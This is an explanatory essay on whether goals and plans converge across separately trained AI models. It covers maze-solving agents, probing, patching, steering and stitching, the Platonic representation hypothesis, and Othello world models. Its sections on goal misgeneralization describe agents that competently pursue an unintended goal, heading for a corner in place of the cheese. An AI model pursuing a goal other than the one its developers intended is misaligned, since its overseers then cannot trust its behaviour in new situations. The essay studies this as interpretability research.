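# Whether goals and plans converge across AI models as perceptual concepts do

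## What it would mean for goals to converge

Neural networks learn a task from examples or rewards, without a programmer writing down the rules. Networks trained separately, from different random starting points, often end up representing objects and scenes in similar ways, which researchers call convergence or universality. It is less clear whether networks also converge in what they aim at and what they are about to do next, partly because people use "goal" and "plan" for several different things inside a network.

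A family of maze-solving networks illustrates the difficulty. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to move a mouse through a maze one square at a time, rewarding them for reaching a piece of cheese. For one network, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. For another, it could be anywhere in a 15-by-15-square region at the top right. Both networks take the mouse to the cheese when it is in the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the first network still takes the mouse to the corner, while the second more often takes it to the cheese.

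The different destinations do not show where the networks differ internally. One network might fail to detect cheese outside the corner. But both might also represent every wall, the cheese's location and even routes in the same way, and still go to different places.

### Map, target, plan and goal

Here, a representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later computation can use. A feature is a single readable element of a representation. The broadest representation a maze network could have is of the world's state, meaning the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese.

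A target representation is narrower than a general map and encodes only where or what the sought object is. We can distinguish the two by changing the maze's walls while keeping the cheese in place. An encoding of the whole maze must then change, while an encoding of the target should stay the same. A network can represent a target without always going to it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found activity that tracks the cheese in a network that sometimes heads for the corner instead.

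If the cheese stays in place, closing a corridor on the way to it changes the route but not the target, so any plan representation must change too. A plan representation is an encoding of the network's own future actions that influences its present one. The influence matters because an observer who can read the map and the target out of a network can often work out the next five moves from those alone, and would then find a "plan" in a network that computes only its next move.

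A network's goal is what its routes have in common across many mazes. In the corner network's training mazes, every route to the cheese is also a route to the corner, so two networks could encode identical plans there and have different goals. Moving the cheese away from the corner reveals the difference because their plans then differ too, although both networks might still encode them in the same format, much as two people can write different itineraries in the same language.

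The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system can have the same content as a belief or as a goal. A system that registers that an earthquake has happened and a system that aims to cause one both represent an earthquake. Finding that content inside a network therefore doesn't show whether it is a belief or a goal.

### Reading and changing what happens inside

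The network that Mini and colleagues studied receives a picture of a maze as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which turns the list it receives into a new one. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture are its activations. One layer produces 32,768 activations per picture, arranged in 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16. The network's final output is a probability for each possible move. The weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, are set during training and don't change from picture to picture as activations do.

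A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains on a network's activations without changing the network. To test whether a layer contains information about the cheese's position, the experimenter records the layer's activations on several thousand mazes, labels each maze by whether the cheese is in, say, the left half, and fits a simple rule that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe uses the rule ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are fitted numbers, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the rule works on new mazes, the layer contains the information.

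A probe's success in reading a property from a network's activations does not show that the network uses that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research. The information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later steps. The probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. A powerful enough probe can also compute the property itself from other information in the activations. To check for this last problem, researchers often train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels, but this cannot detect information that the network leaves unused.

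A network can contain information that does not affect its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe reads the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations does not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flips the answer, although a probe recovers little about the count. Probe results can therefore overstate or understate what a part of a network does.

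So experimenters intervene, for example by erasing what the probe found. If w is the direction along which a linear probe reads a yes-or-no property, the experimenter replaces h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which leaves nothing along that direction, and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), this method, called amnesic probing, showed that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the task depends on the property. If the network gets worse, that is evidence that it uses the property, but a lack of change is harder to interpret because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

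Activation patching replaces activations instead of deleting them. Suppose a network steers a mouse through two mazes that differ only in where the cheese is. A researcher can run the network on both mazes, copy some activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the mouse then heads for where the cheese was in the second maze, later layers were relying on the copied activations for the cheese's position.

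Reading and patching can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid written out as text. Their probe labelled the true goal square as the goal 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the grid, though it tended to label neighbouring squares the same way. Patching a single layer at the prompt positions the probe had read from did not change the model's actions. Patching every layer at once did change them, but only at the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that spelled out the grid or at the token just before the action.

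Steering changes the activations h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. The direction is usually the average difference between activations on two kinds of input. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" from the difference between the network's activations on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector while the network ran, the mouse went for the cheese less. In many mazes, the effect was the same as removing the cheese from the image, which suggests that the vector changed what the network registered rather than weakening a goal. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore good evidence that a direction matters, but only weak evidence about which of the four things it belongs to.

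### What a network would do elsewhere

The corner network is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a network competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the intended objective, R. They call the reward that the network appears to pursue its behavioural objective, R′. A mouse that gets stuck in an unfamiliar maze has lost a capability, whereas one that reaches an empty corner has kept its capability but is pursuing an R′ that differs from R.

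To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the mouse's path τ: that it was produced by an agent pursuing some reward, or by a "device", a policy that optimises nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the network earns little of the intended reward, yet its paths are on average more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation (p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)).

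*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. This matters here because a network that encountered cheese only in the corner could succeed by finding the corner, and may never have learned to detect cheese. Its difference from the other network would then start in perception. To show that the two networks perceive alike but pursue different goals, a study has to show that the corner network detects the cheese it passes.

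During training, the corner network was already disposed to go to the corner even if the cheese was elsewhere, but its behavior didn't show this because the cheese was always in the corner. A disposition is what a system would do across a range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never falls. Chalmers similarly distinguishes between attitudes that are active at a given moment, which in a neural network would be in the activations, and dispositional ones, which would be in the weights. It is disputed whether a goal is a disposition of the whole system or something an experimenter could read from a part of it.

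Experimenters can only sample a disposition. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, do so by placing maze agents in front of two objects at a time. The objects come in 24 combinations of colour and shape, which gives 276 pairs. For each pair, they run 100 mazes and record how often the agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither. Two agents can then be compared on the resulting table of choices, most of which training did not require, without examining their internals.

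### Three grades of convergence

When researchers report that two networks "have the same representation", they may mean any of three things.

- Same information: both networks encode some fact. A probe can read the position of the cheese from either one.
- Same geometry: both arrange their inputs alike. Two mazes that produce nearly the same activations in one network do so in the other as well.
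- Same function: a part of one network can do the work of the matching part in the other. The early layers of one maze network, joined to the late layers of another, still bring the mouse to the cheese.

Researchers usually test for the last grade by stitching, which means cutting two trained networks and joining the front of one to the back of the other, often through a small trained adapter. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that a single simple layer could join image networks with the same design but different random starting points, in many cases without a significant loss of performance.

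Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself is the adapter, but the reverse usually fails because the layer discards information. They count two representations Z₁ and Z₂ as functionally similar for a task Y only if neither adds any information about Y to the other, or I(Z₂;Y|Z₁) = I(Z₁;Y|Z₂) = 0, which requires a working adapter in each direction. The result also depends on the adapter's power, since representations that differ under a rigid comparison may match under a more flexible one.

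They also prove that two representations carrying the same information about the whole input are functionally similar for every task that is a fixed function of that input. This result gives little support to the idea that goals converge. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" can both be worked out from a picture of the maze, so two networks with the same information about the maze could still pursue different goals.

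The same gap affects stitching. Suppose the front of the corner network, joined to the back of the cheese network, sends the mouse to the cheese. This shows that the cheese network's late layers can use the output of the corner network's early layers, so the networks share a usable map. They need not share a goal, because the stitch would work even if the two original networks always sent the mouse to different places once the cheese had moved. Even the claim that they share a map may be too strong. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses successful stitches between networks that had learned to solve the same task from different visual cues, and describes the high similarity scores in such cases as misleading.

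For goals to converge, separately trained networks would have to make the same choices across a wide range of new situations. If goals also turn out to be readable features, researchers could ask whether those features agree in information, geometry or function.

### What depends on the answer

Barez and colleagues distinguish strong from weak universality. In strong universality, the representations themselves approach a shared form. In weak universality, networks share algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but encode them differently. Methods developed on one model may transfer more readily to others if the strong version holds, but findings may stay tied to a family of models or to a task if only the weak one does.

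If goals converge across models, researchers could use small models, whose goals they know from extensive testing, to develop a method for reading goals. They could then apply it, perhaps with some adjustment, to a model whose goals they do not know. There is some reason to expect this to work. Networks trained on the same task face the same pressures, and Langosco and colleagues found that their agents' mistaken goals were consistent across several random starting points.

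If goals do not converge, each model would need its own examination, and a goal reader's success on ten models would be no evidence that it works on an eleventh. There is also some reason to expect this, because training rewards what a network does in the training situations, and many different goals produce the same behaviour there. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) retrained maze agents, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training mazes. In some of their tests, equally capable agents preferred different objects.

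Some of the four things could converge while others don't. Networks could share their maps and their ways of encoding a target but still differ in their goals. A method carried over from one model to another might then locate the cheese correctly but mispredict where the mouse will go.

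## How far perceptual concepts converge, and how that is measured

Most research on convergence concerns networks that process images or text, so its findings about objects and scenes are the benchmark for any claim about goals. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces the subject to research from 2015 on "convergent learning". In 2020, researchers studying circuits proposed that the same features and circuits form in many different networks, which they called universality. A circuit is a small group of connected neurons that together detect something recognisable, such as a curve.

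In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that models either of them well enough will arrive at the same representation of that world.

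Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks also had more similar representations. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

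### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures toward convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer of them suit a hundred tasks than suit ten. The second is capacity. If a single representation is best, two large networks are more likely than two small ones to be able to express it, and so more likely to converge. But capacity alone could also make networks diverge, since a large network can fit the same data in many convoluted ways. The third pressure, simplicity, would counter this. Training tends to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows stronger with network size.

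They also prove convergence for an idealised case. Suppose the world is a sequence of discrete events, and a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, the inner product of its representations f of two observations a and b becomes

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together and c is a constant. The right-hand side depends only on how often things occur together. If pictures and sentences were both lossless relabellings of the same events, a picture network and a sentence network would therefore agree on every distance.

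Colour is a rough example of convergence. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often they appear near each other in photographs, and another from language models trained only on text. Both roughly matched the arrangement found in human perception.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and their captions don't contain exactly the same information. They also limit their argument to systems that have to do many things well, since a system with one narrow purpose may find a shortcut that has little to do with reality. The maze network that always heads for the corner learned a single task, so their hypothesis gives little reason to expect even its map to match another network's.

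### Measuring whether two networks arrange inputs alike

Researchers compare two networks by measuring how similarly each network represents different inputs, then checking whether those similarities match across the two. The AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky calls this measuring "the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Comparing activations number by number makes no sense, because the networks may have different widths and the twelfth neuron in one has no special relation to the twelfth in the other.

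Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of m inputs, one lists the k inputs closest to it in network A, N_A(i), and the k closest in network B, N_B(i), and counts how many appear on both lists:

overlap = (1/m) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Take six pictures and two toy networks that represent each picture by a single number, with k = 2.

| Picture | A | B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | On both lists |
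|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | wolf, cat | wolf, cat | 2 |
| cat | 3 | 6 | dog, wolf | bicycle, dog | 1 |
| bus | 10 | 14 | car, bicycle | car, bicycle | 2 |
| car | 11 | 13 | bus, bicycle | bus, bicycle | 2 |
| bicycle | 13 | 8 | car, bus | cat, car | 1 |

Ten of the twelve places match, so the overlap is 10/12, or 0.83. The chance level is the average overlap we would expect if the labels on B's pictures were shuffled at random. Each of the wolf's neighbours in B would then be equally likely to be any of the other m − 1 pictures, k of which are the wolf's neighbours in A. On average, k/(m − 1) of the places would match, which here is 2/5, or 0.4.

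The score also depends on k. With one neighbour instead of two, the overlap falls to 4/6, because the cat's nearest picture is the dog in A and the bicycle in B, and the bicycle's nearest picture differs too. With five neighbours it is always 1, because both lists contain all the other pictures.

For 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is just under 0.01. The highest overlap Huh and colleagues found between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, about 16 times chance but far below the maximum of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

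Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the distances at once. Let K be the table of inner products between every two inputs in network A, computed after subtracting the average activation, and L the same table for network B. Then

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL)),

where tr(KL) multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. CKA is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale. When each input has only one number, CKA is simply the squared correlation, which is 0.71 for the toy networks. Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same kind. They preferred overlap partly because CKA also counts how far apart unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter.

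### How much similarity arises by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. Part of the problem is the networks' width. CKA also has a chance level, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives its exact value. The average CKA after shuffling is √(d_A·d_B)/(m − 1), where d_A and d_B are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions over which each network spreads its inputs. For the toy networks, this average is 0.2. If both networks instead placed all six pictures at equal distances from one another, which takes five dimensions, CKA would be 1 no matter how we shuffled the labels.

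Depth also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so the best match tends to score higher by chance. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers of two simulated networks with unrelated random numbers, the best CKA score still rose as they added layers.

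To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions a few hundred times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They take the score τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed, and convert the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this calibration cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall geometry.

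Shi and colleagues accept the result for overlap but argue that calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. Overlap has the same chance level at every layer, whereas the chance level of CKA is highest at the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers where the two networks match best. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the best match does, subtracting that level turns a rising trend into a flat or falling one. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four model families, before and after calibration.

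| Language models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The raw score clearly rose more than the chance level only in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend had the same direction as before in all four families. A version of CKA with a chance level of zero at every layer also changed little under calibration. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

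However, the trends are fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three model sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The results also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before comparing models, and leaving out this step at the middle layers of BLOOMZ changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for overlap. The evidence that two networks share neighbours is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they share more of them as they grow.

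### Coarse categories and fine distinctions

If a set of 1,024 pictures contains only two cars, they will probably be neighbours in any competent network. With a million pictures, a vision model can match a car to one in the same pose, while a language model reading the captions matches it to one of the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement holds in larger collections. They kept the original 1,024 pictures but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. It stayed stable only when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1 per cent of it.

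The overlap expected by chance also falls as the collection grows. For ten neighbours among 15 million pictures, it is less than one in a million, so 0.008 is still thousands of times chance. But two networks with the same representation would share neighbours at any level of detail. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models came much closer to this, keeping overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

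Missing detail in the captions does not seem to explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write longer captions and compared how networks rank all the distances between pictures. Agreement between vision and language models levelled off once captions reached 100 to 250 words, at 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, although better at reasoning, do not resemble vision models more closely than older ones do, contrary to what the original trend predicted.

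Alexei Efros, who co-wrote the paper, has advised three of the four researchers who proposed the Platonic hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong, and he considers the differences between models more revealing than the similarities. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic hypothesis paper, answers that finding what models have in common explains more.

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to a change in what the test measures. A picture's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of a thousand belong to the same rough category, but in a collection of 15 million they are near-duplicates, so a larger collection with the same k tests a finer distinction. They repeated the experiment with 256 to 16,384 pictures. Each doubling of the collection lowered the overlap between vision and language models by about a third and the overlap between two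 vision models by about 14 per cent. Overlap due to chance alone would have halved. For language models that differed only in their random seed, the overlap fell by less than 1 per cent, although this figure comes from only four pairs.

This changes how one should describe the collapse, but it still does not support the stronger reading of the Platonic hypothesis. Vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Networks that receive the same kind of input also share much of the detail.

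### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues contrasted local agreement, measured by overlap, with global agreement, measured by CKA. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that overlap depends only on which inputs are close together, while CKA also depends on how close they are. To separate this difference from the one between local and global, they built a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the toy example, network A's tree runs wolf–dog–cat–bus–car–bicycle and network B's runs wolf–dog–cat–bicycle–car–bus, so they share four of their five links.

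After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more minimum-spanning-tree links than chance would produce, and the number generally rose with capability. You et al. take this as evidence that global structure converges too. Shi et al. point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of those the models shared, so the new measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1. The other shared links also exceeded chance in more than 90 per cent of pairs, but Shi et al. could not establish that they become more common as models grow.

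You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and τ now sets the tolerance. A 10 per cent mismatch in length gives a weight of 0.91 when τ = 1, 0.39 when τ = 0.1 and almost nothing when τ = 0.01. The scores necessarily fall as τ shrinks, and at τ = 0.01 less than 6 per cent of the original agreement remained. What tells more against convergence is that the rise with capability also flattened out, for neighbours and for trees.

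Shi and colleagues explain much of the dispute by ordering these tests from strong to weak. If the distances between inputs are the same in two networks, their order is also the same, and if their order is the same, every input has the same neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, stretching all the long distances in one network would leave every input's neighbours unchanged but could lower CKA considerably. The Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on distances in its idealised case, but its main evidence concerns neighbours, so its conclusion could be too strong even if the evidence is sound.

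*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis without first specifying which differences between two representations count as only differences of format. Representations can match almost trivially on a small set of inputs if any linear transformation is allowed, but those from models with different designs and training objectives will generally fail to match if distances have to be exactly the same.

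*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for why networks would agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. It proposes that networks represent an object as a weighted sum of a few attributes, such as "furry" or "has wheels". The attributes belong to the object, but their weights and the directions in which a network encodes them depend on the network and its training. Two objects that share many attributes will then be close together in any good network, but their exact distance will vary.

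Some of their experiments support this. When they broke representations down into sparse features, which are meant to correspond to attributes, the features often matched better across vision and language models than the original activations did. Networks also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as expected if part of the disagreement is noise from too few examples.

### Stitching as a test of function

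Two networks can arrange their inputs similarly even when neither can use the other's activations. Stitching directly tests whether one network can use the other's activations. The experimenter freezes the early layers f of one network and the late layers g of the other, then trains only an adapter s between them, usually a linear map plus a constant. The combined network computes g(s(f(x))) for an input x.

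Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. This would make sense if most visual tasks begin with detecting edges and textures and differ only in later steps. Success in joining networks at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layers closest to their decisions are interchangeable too.

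Stitching can succeed even when geometric measures show little agreement. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks remained functionally compatible although their representations were misaligned.

### What to expect of goals

Vision networks agree far above chance about which things are alike, and a simple adapter lets the early layers of one network replace those of another. But their concepts are not identical, nor are the distances between them, so it would be unfair to require either of two agents' goals before calling those goals convergent.

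Maze agents that differ only in their random seed should be compared with the language models that differed only in theirs, whose overlap stayed nearly the same as the test became finer. If two such agents agreed when the options were very different but not when they were close, their goals would have converged about as far as the representations of a vision model and a language model have. That would be a real similarity, but a weaker one than was found between the language models that differed only in seed.

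## Models of the world's state in Othello players and learned simulators

A vision network receives the scene it represents, but a network that receives only a list of moves from a board game can represent the board only by inferring it from those moves. Othello has become the standard test of whether networks do this.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then flip. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Telling which moves are legal requires knowing the colours of the discs on the board, and a single move can change many of those colours.

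### Recovering the board from a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue such lists. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, which start occupied. Nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from only about 140,000 championship games.

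In new games, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot explain the low error rate, because when Li and colleagues removed every training game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, the resulting network still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

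Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A non-linear probe, a small two-layer network, misclassified 26.2 per cent of squares when applied to an untrained network and 1.7 per cent when applied to the trained one. (Even random weights preserve some information about which moves came earlier.) The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form.

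To test whether the network uses this representation, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06 with the adjustment and 2.59 without it. The network therefore computes its moves from the represented board, even when it could never have encountered that board.

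### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because of their labels, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues therefore relabelled that player's discs "mine" and the opponent's "yours".

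The first three moves of a game show how the two labellings differ. It starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, trapping the white disc on D5 and turning it black. White replies at C6, which traps the D5 disc diagonally and turns it white again. Black then plays D6, which turns the D5 disc black again.

| Last move | Next to move | C5 | D5 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
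| Black C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |
| White C6 | Black | black, mine | white, yours | white, yours |
| Black D6 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |

The disc on C5 stays black, but its new label switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move. The disc on D5 is always "yours" even though it changes colour twice, because each flip gives it to the player who has just moved.

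If m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and p is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, then a disc's colour is the product mp, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A network that encodes m and p along two separate directions has the information needed to determine the colour, but a linear probe can only add weighted activations, and no weighted sum of m and p separates black from white. A non-linear probe can recover the colour because it can, in effect, multiply m and p.

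With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score roughly 75 per cent, since about half the squares are occupied in an average position. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the model's board state by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues.

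Someone who compared two such networks using linear probes for black and white would have concluded that neither had a simple representation of the board, though both might have had the same one. A probe could miss a goal for the same reason. If a maze agent encoded its destination relative to the mouse, for example, a linear probe for absolute positions might not find it. Even the "mine" and "yours" account of Othello may be incomplete. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a structure that separate probes for each square ignore.

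### The same board in different networks

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. Even the smallest network predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and linear probes could recover the board state from all of them. At each layer, the probes were about as accurate in a small network as in a large one.

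However, not all the networks used their representation of the board to predict moves. Changing it in a one-layer network had little effect on the predictions, whereas a four-layer network responded much as the eight-layer one did. In the eight-layer network, changes to the last two layers had no effect, although probes were close to their most accurate there. So the small and large networks had much of the same information but did not use it in the same way.

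The information in the one-layer network is also less impressive than it sounds. Probes are about 91 per cent accurate after a single layer, but Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's score means little until one compares it with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The relevant quantity is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

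The moves in Othello determine the board, so the highest possible score is 100 per cent. Much of the board can be worked out from who placed each disc, without tracking flips. The best score in the eight-layer network is 99.6 per cent. If we take the 91 per cent available after one layer as the baseline, that score covers about 96 per cent of the gap between the baseline and 100 per cent.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, each predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

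To compare two models, Yuan and Søgaard recorded the final-layer activations F₁ and F₂ at the same steps of the same games. They then used Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best lays one set of points over another, to find the map W that minimises ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. They measured the average cosine similarity between WF₁ and F₂, which is 100 per cent when the activations point in the same direction. They also searched for a map without using the information about which activations matched, by training a second network to distinguish the two models' activations and adjusting W until the network no longer could. The similarities ranged from 69 to 93 per cent with matched activations and from 73 to 97 per cent without.

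Yuan and Søgaard take these scores as strong evidence that the models learn the same board, but there are three reasons to doubt this. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and after that much training on random games, 27 to 38 per cent of their top predictions were illegal. The activations might also agree because both models keep track of how many moves have passed. Finally, BART and Mistral scored 97 per cent without matched activations but only 79 per cent with them, although knowing the right matches should raise the score.

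Yuan and Søgaard also give no chance level, which can be high after a rotation. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) rotated one set of random vectors onto another and got a similarity of 0.68. The chance level depends on the number and length of the vectors, so it may differ for Yuan and Søgaard, but readers cannot interpret a score of 69 per cent without knowing it.

Chawla and colleagues studied networks that had each learned two games at once. One pair was ordinary Othello and a version with the square names scrambled. The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.03, no better than chance, but a rotation raised it to 0.98. When they applied one such rotation to the activations in the middle of an ordinary game, the network predicted the corresponding moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly at every layer except the last.

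In another pair of games, one network learned both Othello and a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping and players can move next to any of their own discs. Directions found for ordinary Othello could edit the network's internal board in the variant nearly as well as directions found for the variant itself. This shows that a network's map of the board can keep the same form under different names and rules, but not that separately trained networks converge, since both games shared a network.

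### Many local rules and incomplete maps

A person would work out the board by replaying the moves one at a time. A transformer with eight layers cannot do this for a 60-move game, because each layer carries out only one step of the computation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that responds when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule covers only one stretch of one line, and it is wrong, for example, when B4 and C4 both belong to the opponent and D4 is empty, because the move then flips nothing along that line.

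To find out how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one later layer. They then switched off the neurons linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do some of what the trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to recognise the move.

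One Othello-playing network may sometimes predict legal moves without first computing the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network increasingly often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use that representation as well.

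These findings complicate the idea that Othello networks converge. Two networks could represent the same board but compute it using different sets of local rules. This would be the reverse of weak universality, in which networks share a computation but encode its results differently. Singh and colleagues examined only one trained network, so we do not know whether another would learn the same rules.

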